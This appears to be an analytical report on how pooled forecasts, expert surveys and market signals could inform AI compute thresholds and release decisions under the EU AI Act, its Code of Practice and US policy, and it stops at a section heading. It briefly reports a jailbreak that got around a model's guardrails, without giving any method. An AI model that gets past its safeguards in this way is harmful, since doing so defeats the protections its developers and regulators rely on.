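# How governments use pooled forecasts, expert surveys and market signals in AI compute and model release policy

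## What pooled forecasts are and which decisions they can inform

A pooled forecast, or forecast aggregate, is one estimate that combines the forecasts of several people, companies or models. Central banks combine economists' inflation forecasts, and weather services average many runs of the same computer model. The practice is newer in AI policy. Legislators and regulators have to write rules for AI models before anyone knows what those models will be able to do. A pooled forecast gives them a numerical estimate of some of what they don't know, such as how many models will exceed a given size in 2028 or how likely a model is to help an amateur make a pathogen.

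Pooled forecasts can inform two kinds of decision. The first is where to set the threshold above which a model or its developer has legal duties. The second is whether a company may release a finished model, and with what safeguards.

### Compute thresholds

The EU and California both set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, when there is not yet a model to test.

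Compute thresholds have two drawbacks: the compute used to train a model only loosely indicates what the model can do, and the amounts keep growing. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute used to train the largest models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, the largest training run in one year uses a twenty-fifth of the compute of the largest run two years later. Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to guess how many models will exceed it by the time the rule takes effect, and a forecast can help with that.

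The EU's AI Act presumes, under Article 51, that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The European Commission can amend this threshold. The main US federal instrument, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has no compute threshold. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices in carrying out that law to matter well beyond California.

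### Release decisions

Developers still make most release decisions. A company needs no permit to put a general-purpose model on the EU market. If the model falls into the systemic-risk category, the company has to assess and reduce the model's risks. The Commission can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and can fine the company if it doesn't comply.

Developers can also release a model to a limited group. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, at first gave its Mythos model only to selected partners because the model was good at exploiting software flaws. It then made Fable, a version for public use with extra guardrails. Developers sometimes withhold a model altogether. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that in November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their own decisions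 to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards.

The US government broke with this pattern in June 2026. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, described how officials put export controls on Mythos and Fable after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched both models off for customers until the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to making the process permanent.

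On paper, the scheme is voluntary rather than a form of licensing. The executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before they share a covered model with other trusted partners, and it rules out reading this as a mandatory permit. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service note in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this leaves a gap, because a major developer can decline. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that after the export controls no company will feel free to decline. The Center is an advocacy organisation hostile to the administration, but part of Conner's evidence is OpenAI's own statement that it began with a limited preview at the government's request. Outsiders can't settle the point from the rules themselves. Officials reportedly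 finished the detailed framework in August, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

A November 2026 bill would make these voluntary reviews mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and companies would generally have to adopt its recommendations before deploying the model. For now, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026.

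No pooled forecast appears in any of these accounts. The export controls followed a finding about a model that already existed, and the order's benchmark also tests finished or nearly finished models. A forecast is most useful earlier, while the developer is still deciding what to build and which safeguards to prepare.

### Three sources of forecasts

An expert survey puts the same questions to a chosen group, usually once, and the organisers publish the median or average answer. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Changing the wording of the question can shift the answer more than a year of new developments does. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues report these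 figures in a review that language models drafted and researchers checked, so it is more reliable on methods than on individual figures.

Forecasting panels and platforms ask repeat participants for the probability that an event will clearly have happened by a set date, and participants can revise their answers as news arrives. Panels invite their members, who are sometimes specialists and sometimes superforecasters (generalists with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments). Platforms such as Metaculus are open to anyone, score their users and combine users' current forecasts into a single, continually updated forecast. Metaculus's median date for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human ability across most tasks) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That date depends on Metaculus's own criteria, which Sarma and colleagues consider easier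 to meet than many definitions.

The remaining source is market prices. A prediction market trades contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents, observers read the price as a probability of about 30%, reasoning that anyone who disagrees can expect to profit by trading. Share prices and interest rates also reflect beliefs about AI, but an analyst needs an economic model to derive a probability from them.

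### Combining several forecasts into one

A market combines forecasts automatically, but with surveys, panels and platforms somebody has to choose a formula for combining them, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose five forecasters estimate the chance that a new model will play a decisive part in a serious cyberattack within a year of its release, and answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by the number of forecasters, here 97 divided by 5, or 19.4%. The median is the middle forecast when they are ranked from lowest to highest, here 10%.

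The geometric mean of odds method first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 60% becomes 1.5. It then multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root, which gives about 0.135. Converting these pooled odds o back into a probability with o/(1 + o) gives 11.9%.

If a rule required extra safeguards at 15%, the mean would trigger it and the other two would not, even though all three are calculated from the same five opinions. The formulas also react differently when one participant changes an answer, whether sincerely or to gain an advantage.

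| The five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 19.4% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Highest answer goes up to 99% | 27.2% | 10% | 23.8% |
| Lowest answer goes down to 0.01% | 19.0% | 10% | 4.5% |

The bottom row matters most where the forecasters are companies with products to sell. Someone who wants the risk to look small can barely shift the mean, but can cut the geometric mean of odds by more than half with a single answer close to zero. An answer of exactly zero would make it zero. The median doesn't move in either case, but it ignores how far the minority's answers are from the rest. If three people answer 1% and two answer 90%, the median is 1%.

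On ordinary questions with forecasters who are trying to be right, the evidence favours pooling forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions, and this method beat both the mean and the median. It did better still after "extremising", which pushes the pooled forecast further towards 0 or 1. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives part of the explanation. A person whose honest estimate is 2% can err upwards by a long way but downwards by at most two points, so random error pushes the mean, but not the median, towards 50%.

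There is still a case for the plain mean. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* opens with someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. If one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is the mean of the two, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. That difference is worrying for a catastrophic risk, and extremising makes it worse. Squaring the odds, for example, turns a 10% estimate into 1.2%. A regulator who fears a missed danger more than a false alarm has reason to prefer the mean, even if it would score worse in a forecasting tournament.

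### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. *Brier Score*, by the developers of the forecast-checking software package scores, gives the common form for yes-or-no events as (x − y)², where x is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The median forecast of 10% from the example scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if no attack occurs and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if one does. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. A single event is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, so organisers average the score over many events.

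Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who believes p but reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. This incentive works only if the forecaster cares about the score above other interests. A company may accept a bad score some years later if a dishonest forecast helps it launch a product now.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster can achieve this by always quoting the long-run average, without distinguishing one case from another. Calibration also takes many cases to check. If 20 events are each given a 70% chance, anything from 12 to 16 occurrences is unremarkable, so the record could look much the same whether the true rate was 60% or 80%. Calibration is even harder to check for rare events.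 If 100 risks are each given a 1% chance and the true figure is 3%, there is still about a one in five chance that at most one occurs, which would be consistent with the 1% forecast.

Many of the dangers that worry AI regulators are of this rare kind, and there aren't a hundred comparable cases to study. Sarma and colleagues found that AI forecasting lacks the resolved questions needed to check calibration. They also warn that a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events, and they cite a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely about AI risk after months of structured debate.

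### Four roles for a forecast

How much harm a bad forecast can do depends on what action the rules tie to it. In its weakest role, a forecast is background reading in an official report or briefing, and nobody has to act on it. Two officials can accept the same figure and still choose differently because they weigh security against innovation differently. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts partly because a minister who is given a 20% chance of some event learns almost nothing about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely one event is if another happens. For example, an official could ask how likely an incident would be with a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and how likely it would be with one at 10^26.

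A law or code can also require a developer to include a forecast in a document it files with the regulator, in which case leaving it out is a breach. The forecast still doesn't automatically determine any decision, but the regulator can ask how the company arrived at the number and compare it with what happened.

An authority can use a forecast to justify a rule, for instance by citing it to show that a threshold will cover only a handful of companies. Any error in the forecast then carries over into the rule. If the forecast later changes, the rule stays the same until somebody amends it, so a temporary distortion does less damage but the effects of a lasting one continue for longer.

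The strongest role for a forecast is as an automatic trigger, where a rule imposes a duty or stops a release once the estimate passes a stated level. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, came close. According to the forum post *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, if OpenAI reached a model with "critical" risk, or forecast that it would, it would continue to build up capabilities only if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. But the forecast was OpenAI's own rather than a pooled one, and the policy did not state a probability that would trigger the condition. The post also complains that the accompanying promise to "focus our efforts" on safety committed OpenAI to nothing concrete. A working trigger would need an exact question, a cut-off, a date and a formula for combining the answers,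 and anyone with an interest in the outcome would know which number to try to influence. Sarma and colleagues also want triggers, but ones that depend on observation, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own.

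## The EU's plan to pool AI companies' forecasts of their own risk

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to estimating when their own models will reach the next level of danger. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has discussed pooling such estimates across companies, but this is still a proposal.

The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the forecasting commitments. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. Many signatories probably don't have to make forecasts, because the chapter is relevant only to providers of general-purpose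 AI models with systemic risk, and the Commission says there are only a small number of these.

### What each company has to estimate

Each signatory with such a model writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document explaining how it will assess its models' systemic risks and keep them acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the company to define systemic risk tiers in this framework. A tier is a measurable level of capability, and the company has to describe the safeguards it would need if its model reached that level. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can already do.

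Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the company then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. For example, if its best model has reached the second of four tiers for cyberattacks, it has to estimate when it will have one that exceeds the second tier. A model kept for internal use counts too, because the measure refers to having a model, not selling it.

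The company makes a separate estimate for each risk that has tiers. Tiers are compulsory for four risks, so the company must make at least four estimates. The four risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people.

These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions". A range such as "12 to 24 months" is hard to check if the company hasn't said how likely it thinks the range is to be right. A distribution attaches probabilities to dates, for example a 10% chance within six months, 50% within 12 and 90% within 24. A distribution also helps the company plan. If it needs nine months to prepare the safeguards for the next tier, there is a more than 10% chance under this distribution that it will reach the tier before they are ready, even though the median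 date leaves three months to spare.

The same sentence of the Code lets companies take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers", but doesn't require them to. They must, however, provide a justification that covers the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. An estimate of 18 months, for instance, might assume that the company's training compute triples in that time and that nobody finds a much cheaper way to train the same model.

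Measure 3.1, which covers broader forecasts, requires companies to gather information about each risk from sources other than the model itself. Samwald and colleagues list eight example methods, including expert panels, literature reviews, and forecasts of general trends such as algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a given ability requires), compute use, and the supply of data and energy. A company can choose other methods, but it must use what it gathers to model the risk and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

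That decision is where a forecast could affect a release. Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. It must also act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding the model back, if the risks are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable". If a company expects to reach the next tier in three months and its safeguards will take a year, its own forecast is evidence that this condition applies. But the measure sets no number of months for "soon" and no probability for "reasonably foreseeable", so the company judges whether the condition is met, and the forecast doesn't automatically trigger action.

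### What frameworks contain

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, gives some idea of what a full answer could look like. METR is a US research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The template's section on timelines has gaps for a probability and a number of months, then for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which are the dates by which the company sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding its current highest tier. It also has space for the justification, assumptions and uncertainties. METR left all the gaps blank, so the template is not evidence of what any company expects.

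The template does show why a company needs the estimate early. METR's example tier for cyberattacks is a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company that waited for test results on the finished model could already have built it without that security in place.

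In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices align with the Code and with California's SB 53. The framework gives external research, literature reviews, market analyses and consultation with experts as examples of the information OpenAI uses besides tests of the model. These match several of the methods in Measure 3.1. The examples don't include trend forecasting, but OpenAI may still use it, and may have estimated when it will reach its next tiers.

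Published frameworks are weak evidence on this point. Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of approving it internally, but the public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues also let companies remove sensitive commercial information from that summary, which could easily include the expected date of a much stronger model. A company whose published framework has no dates may still have given them to the AI Office, and outsiders can't tell it from a company that never made the estimate.

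### The proposal to ask every company the same questions

The signatories set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. At its meeting on 27 March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and a panel on AI, presented a format for pooled forecasts. Companies would answer questions twice a year, and the organisers would anonymise and aggregate the answers. The companies asked about the frequency and how the exercise would affect compliance. The AI Office promised to come back with a concrete approach.

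Each company defines its own risk tiers, so the estimates in their frameworks are about different events. One company's next tier for biological risk might be a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen, while another's might be a model that helps an expert design a new one. Averaging the dates when they expect to reach those tiers would not give a forecast of either event. To pool their forecasts, every company needs to answer the same question, such as when a model will first pass an agreed set of eight-hour hacking challenges.

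The wording of the Code suggests that a company couldn't comply just by taking part in the pooled forecast. Measure 1.1(2)(c) is about when the company itself will have a more dangerous model, and the pooled forecast is only one input it may use. The company would still have to file its own estimate with its own reasons.

Deciding how often to collect forecasts is harder. Companies reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework no longer works. With two rounds a year, a company would have a fairly recent pooled forecast at each reassessment. But six months between rounds is still long when some forecasts may put the event only six or eight months away, because it could happen before the next round.

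The AI Office has limited power to make the exercise compulsory. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office can issue guidance to clarify the Code's concepts, and it will review the Code at least every two years. If the text changes, the Commission invites signatories to sign the new version. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

The Taskforce met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy, covers monitoring models after release, competitive pressure and copyright, but doesn't mention forecasting. The meeting ended with an overview of current initiatives under the Code, which may have included forecasting. The AI Office doesn't appear to have published a concrete approach or the results of a first round since then, so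 nobody can yet trace a pooled forecast's effect on a decision.

### Why a company might name a late date

The main argument for asking companies is that they know most about their own models. A company knows how large its next training run will be, how its unfinished models are doing in tests and what unpublished methods it has. Outside forecasters have to guess all of this from past releases.

But a company may gain from giving a late date for when its models will reach the next tier. If it gives an early one, the AI Office may ask why its safeguards aren't ready, and Measure 4.2 may require it to act before going further. A late date postpones both problems, and the company can give one without an outright lie by picking the later end of an honest range or defining the tier so that its models take longer to reach it.

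Some companies have reasons to forecast that risks will arrive sooner. A company seeking investors may want to seem close to a powerful model, and one that favours stricter rules may want to stress how little time is left. All companies want to avoid regulatory trouble, but these other motives vary from company to company, so their effects might partly cancel out in a pool.

The AI Office has several ways to test a date it doesn't believe. Officials can read the full justification and compare it with the Model Report, the safety document the company files for each model. In that report, the company has to describe in broad terms how it will develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ. An estimate of 24 months would look odd beside plans for a large jump in hacking ability by the spring. Companies also have to log how and why they change their frameworks,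 so officials can spot a date that slips at every update. Employees could also report an earlier date they had seen on an internal roadmap. Samwald and colleagues say one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

A wrong date is not in itself a breach of the Code, which treats information about future developments as subject to change. Officials would have to show that the estimate was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time, which is difficult if the justification is well written. A bad record might still count against the company. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to leave a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If the AI Office reads this to include timeline estimates, it could ask for a wider margin from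 a company whose past estimates were too late.

The AI Office also needs staff with the time and knowledge to make these comparisons. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the chapter's drafting doubted that it had them. In a July 2025 statement, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they praised the office's staff but wrote that there were too few of them, that they faced constant urgent deadlines, and that nobody had the job of following the most advanced AI development and working out what it meant for the office. They called for a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on the most advanced models, an AI safety unit expanded to 100 people, and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. Their criticism deserves weight because they had worked alongside the AI Office for nine months, although staffing may have improved since.

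A foresight unit would give the AI Office its own forecast to compare with the companies' pooled one. Suppose public trends led the unit to expect a dangerous level of hacking ability in nine months, while the companies' pooled forecast was 18 months. The companies might know of an obstacle that outsiders had missed, or they might be skewing their answers. Either way, officials would know to ask about the difference.

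### Eight companies and a false answer

In an invented example, eight companies each say how many months they will need to build a model that passes an agreed test of hacking ability. Their honest answers are 6, 8, 9, 12, 12, 15, 18 and 24, which give a mean of 13 months and a median of 12. The table shows how much the mean and median change if the company that expects to need six months gives a different answer, or if others do the same.

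| Answers | Mean | Median | Earliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| First company says 15 instead of 6 | 14.1 | 13.5 | 8 |
| First company says 60 instead of 6 | 19.75 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Three earliest companies all say 60 | 32.6 | 21 | 12 |
| All eight add six months | 19 | 18 | 12 |

As with the five cyberattack forecasts earlier, an extreme answer has little effect on the median. When the first company says 60, the mean rises by more than half, while the median rises by only six weeks.

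In the second row, an answer of 15 moves the median just as far as an answer of 60, and it would not look suspicious because another company gave the same answer honestly. Taking the median therefore removes any extra gain from an absurd answer, but a company can still benefit from a plausible false one. The median also offers little protection when several companies shade their answers. If all eight add six months, both averages rise by six months and the answers are no more spread out than before, so a regulator looking only at the pool would see nothing wrong.

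Regulators also have to decide whether they need an average. Each company is forecasting its own model, so a median of 12 months means that about half of them expect to have a model that passes the test within a year. The earliest forecast is six months, so defences need to be ready by then. One false answer from the leading company would be enough to hide that date.

The organisers could instead ask all eight companies when any company will first pass the test. The companies would then be forecasting the same event, and a median would be a sensible summary. But each would have inside knowledge only of its own progress. The leader would know that the answer was about six months, but the other seven forecasts could easily move the median away from it.

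If companies submit distributions, the organisers must also choose whether to average the probabilities or the dates. Suppose one company is sure that an event will happen between 6 and 12 months from now, another is sure that it will happen between 24 and 30 months from now, and each thinks all dates in its range are equally likely. Averaging their probabilities gives a 10% chance that the event will happen by a little after month 7 and a 50% chance by month 12. Averaging their dates, percentile by percentile, gives a range of 15 to 21 months, a period in which neither company thinks the event can happen. Averaging the probabilities is therefore better for early warning.

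The pooled forecast may also change what companies file. A company that privately estimates six months could cite the median of 12 to justify putting nine in its framework, even though its competitors know less about its models than it does. A company that planned to file 36 months might choose an earlier date to avoid the embarrassment of explaining why it expected to be so far behind everyone else.

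### Anonymity in a small pool

The chairs explain in their statement on the Future of Life Institute page that they drafted the chapter assuming only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. Not all of those will have signed the Code. The group could grow if the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays where it is, but for now removing the names would do little to hide which company gave which answer.

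Each participant can subtract its own answer from the pooled result. If the organisers publish a mean of 13 months for eight companies, the one that said 24 can work out that the other seven average about 11.4. Two companies that share their answers can work out the average of the remaining six. A change in membership can reveal a single company's answer. If a ninth company joins, the mean rises to 14 and the other eight haven't changed their answers, the newcomer must have said 22, because nine times 14 is 126 and the first eight answers add up to 104.

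A median is harder to trace to individual companies. But the earliest forecast date, which would be very useful to a regulator, is always a single company's answer, and people in the industry could probably guess which company's. Written reasons are even riskier, since a sentence about an unusual training method or a new data centre might identify the company that wrote it.

Samwald and colleagues note that the AI Office will treat what companies send it under Article 78, the AI Act's confidentiality rule. Such a rule limits what officials may pass on, but it does not stop a competitor from doing the subtraction. If an outside organisation collects the answers, companies will also want to know whether the same duty binds it.

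The AI Office would have to decide whether to see the companies' names. Companies may be franker if it doesn't, because nobody could hold an early date against them. But a company could then say six months in the anonymous survey and 24 months in its framework, and officials couldn't connect the two. They could still compare the survey's median with the median of the dates in the frameworks, if the questions and tiers were similar enough. A large gap would suggest that at least one company was giving two different answers, but wouldn't show which.

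### Competition law

Sharing forecasts between competitors also raises a legal problem under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. Companies can break this rule without fixing prices, because rivals that know each other's confidential plans have less reason to compete hard. When a company expects a much stronger model is a good indication of its launch plans. In the example, the leading company expects one in six months and can work out that the others expect one in 14 months on average. It might then decide that it can safely delay a release or keep its prices up.

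The Code lets companies use estimates "produced with other providers", but this doesn't exempt them from these rules. Samwald and colleagues encourage companies to share information about systemic risks, provided they protect sensitive information and comply with EU law. A neutral organiser would help by keeping individual answers away from competitors. Lawyers would still have to assess what a participant could infer from the published result, even with the AI Office as chair.

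Pooling forecasts could harm safety as well as competition, because a company that learns it is behind may hurry. Some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company considers advancing its own models because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. CADE reported that at the July meeting the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. If a pooled forecast put competitors close to a dangerous tier, a company would have a reason to start preparing its case for an exception.

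Forecasts of general trends, like those Measure 3.1 covers, would be safer to pool. Eight companies could forecast how much less compute a given ability will require a year from now without revealing their own schedules. The pooled forecast would leave out what each company knows about its own next model, but the AI Office should be getting that information anyway, in frameworks that competitors don't see in full.

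## Forecasts of how many models a compute threshold will catch

The AI Office could use pooled company forecasts to estimate when dangerous abilities might arrive, but not how many models it will have to supervise. That number depends on where the compute threshold is and how many training runs exceed it. Two research groups forecast it in spring 2025, and a study for the European Commission included a third forecast later that year. All three rely mainly on statistical models of the industry rather than a panel's opinions.

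### Article 51 and how its number can change

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

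A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues expect this to be difficult before training, when there is no model to test. They estimate that one to three weeks before the main training run starts, a developer typically knows that the model will exceed the threshold.

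Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does so through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without reopening all of it. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either body can block the act by objecting, but neither can rewrite it. The largest training runs can roughly double in size during a six-month review.

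The Act gives algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper computing lets more developers pass 10^25 FLOP with models that are no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it. Article 51 doesn't mention the number of models or the size of the AI Office's staff, so an overloaded regulator isn't by itself one of the grounds in the article. But a forecast of how many models will pass 10^25 FLOP could help to show that the threshold no longer picks out the most advanced ones.

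### The dispute over raising the threshold

By July 2025, France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that outside experts also supported a revision, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code of Practice's safety chapter. They also wanted a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets companies contest the presumption, so the experts probably had a more workable procedure in mind. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

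That autumn the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. The one on compute, by Erben and colleagues, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The studies don't represent the Commission's position, although the JRC (2025) described the work as a close collaboration with the AI Office. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, objected to any threshold based on a single measure, which it saw as a departure from the Act's original approach of regulating AI systems by their use without favouring one technology over another.

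The Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold in April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. The EU amended the AI Act that summer. According to the National Law Review, the amendments postponed duties for many high-risk AI systems but not for general-purpose models. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models therefore began on 2 August. They include fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

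In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold since then.

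If the threshold stays at 10^25, the AI Office's workload will grow every year. Raising it to 10^26 would remove the presumption from every model in between, and the Commission would then have to designate any dangerous one individually, with evidence. Which drawback is greater depends partly on how many models will fall on each side of the threshold.

### How Kumar and Manning made their forecast

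In April 2025, Kumar and Manning published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the first detailed forecast of how many models compute thresholds will catch. They used data from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable AI models and estimates the compute used to train them. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2024 because its records still looked incomplete.

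Kumar and Manning began by estimating the total compute the world would use for AI. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while Romeo Dean's separate forecast, based on chip production and efficiency, put growth in compute for all AI work at 3.4-fold a year. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which produces growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They acknowledge that this weighting is subjective.

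Only part of that compute goes into training models for release, because companies also need it to run experiments and serve customers. Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. Public estimates of this share vary widely. One by Epoch put it at 90% in 2024.

The next assumption was the share of each year's training compute that the largest single run uses. In 2020, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the compute in the database. The forecast uses a range of 5% to 50%, weighted towards the lower end because Kumar and Manning expected more companies to train at the largest scale.

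Finally, they divided the compute among models of different sizes. Models up to a fraction m of the largest model's size receive a share m^k of all training compute, where k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models up to a tenth of the largest model's size receive 10% of the compute, and larger models receive the other 90%.

As a simplified example, suppose developers use 10^28 FLOP in a year to train models for release, and the largest run takes a tenth of it, or 10^27. Models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP then share 90% of the total, or 9 × 10^27. If a typical model in that band uses the geometric mean of its two ends, about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the band contains about 28 models. The band from 10^25 to 10^26 gets a tenth as much compute for models a tenth of the size, so it also contains about 28. Each tenfold band would contain about 57 models if the largest run took 5% of the total, and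 about six if it took half.

Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different random values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives their median for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
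| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows by more each year, because the largest run moves further above the threshold and more models fit between the two. Raising the threshold tenfold delays reaching a similar count by about two years. The forecast is for 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028.

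These are not forecasts of how many models the AI Act will cover. Some developers will offer their models only in China, for instance, and the Act may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. But a company that substantially modifies somebody else's model can acquire duties of its own. Kumar and Manning didn't count those cases or try to predict whether companies would train smaller models to avoid the threshold.

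As a check, the forecasters used the same method to "predict" the years 2020 to 2023, and the 90% intervals contained every observed count. This supports the forecast less than they claim. They call it considerable evidence that the forecast will hold, but they had used data from those same years to choose their assumptions, and some of the intervals were so wide that a miss was unlikely. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128, and the actual number was 54.

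### Changing the growth rate

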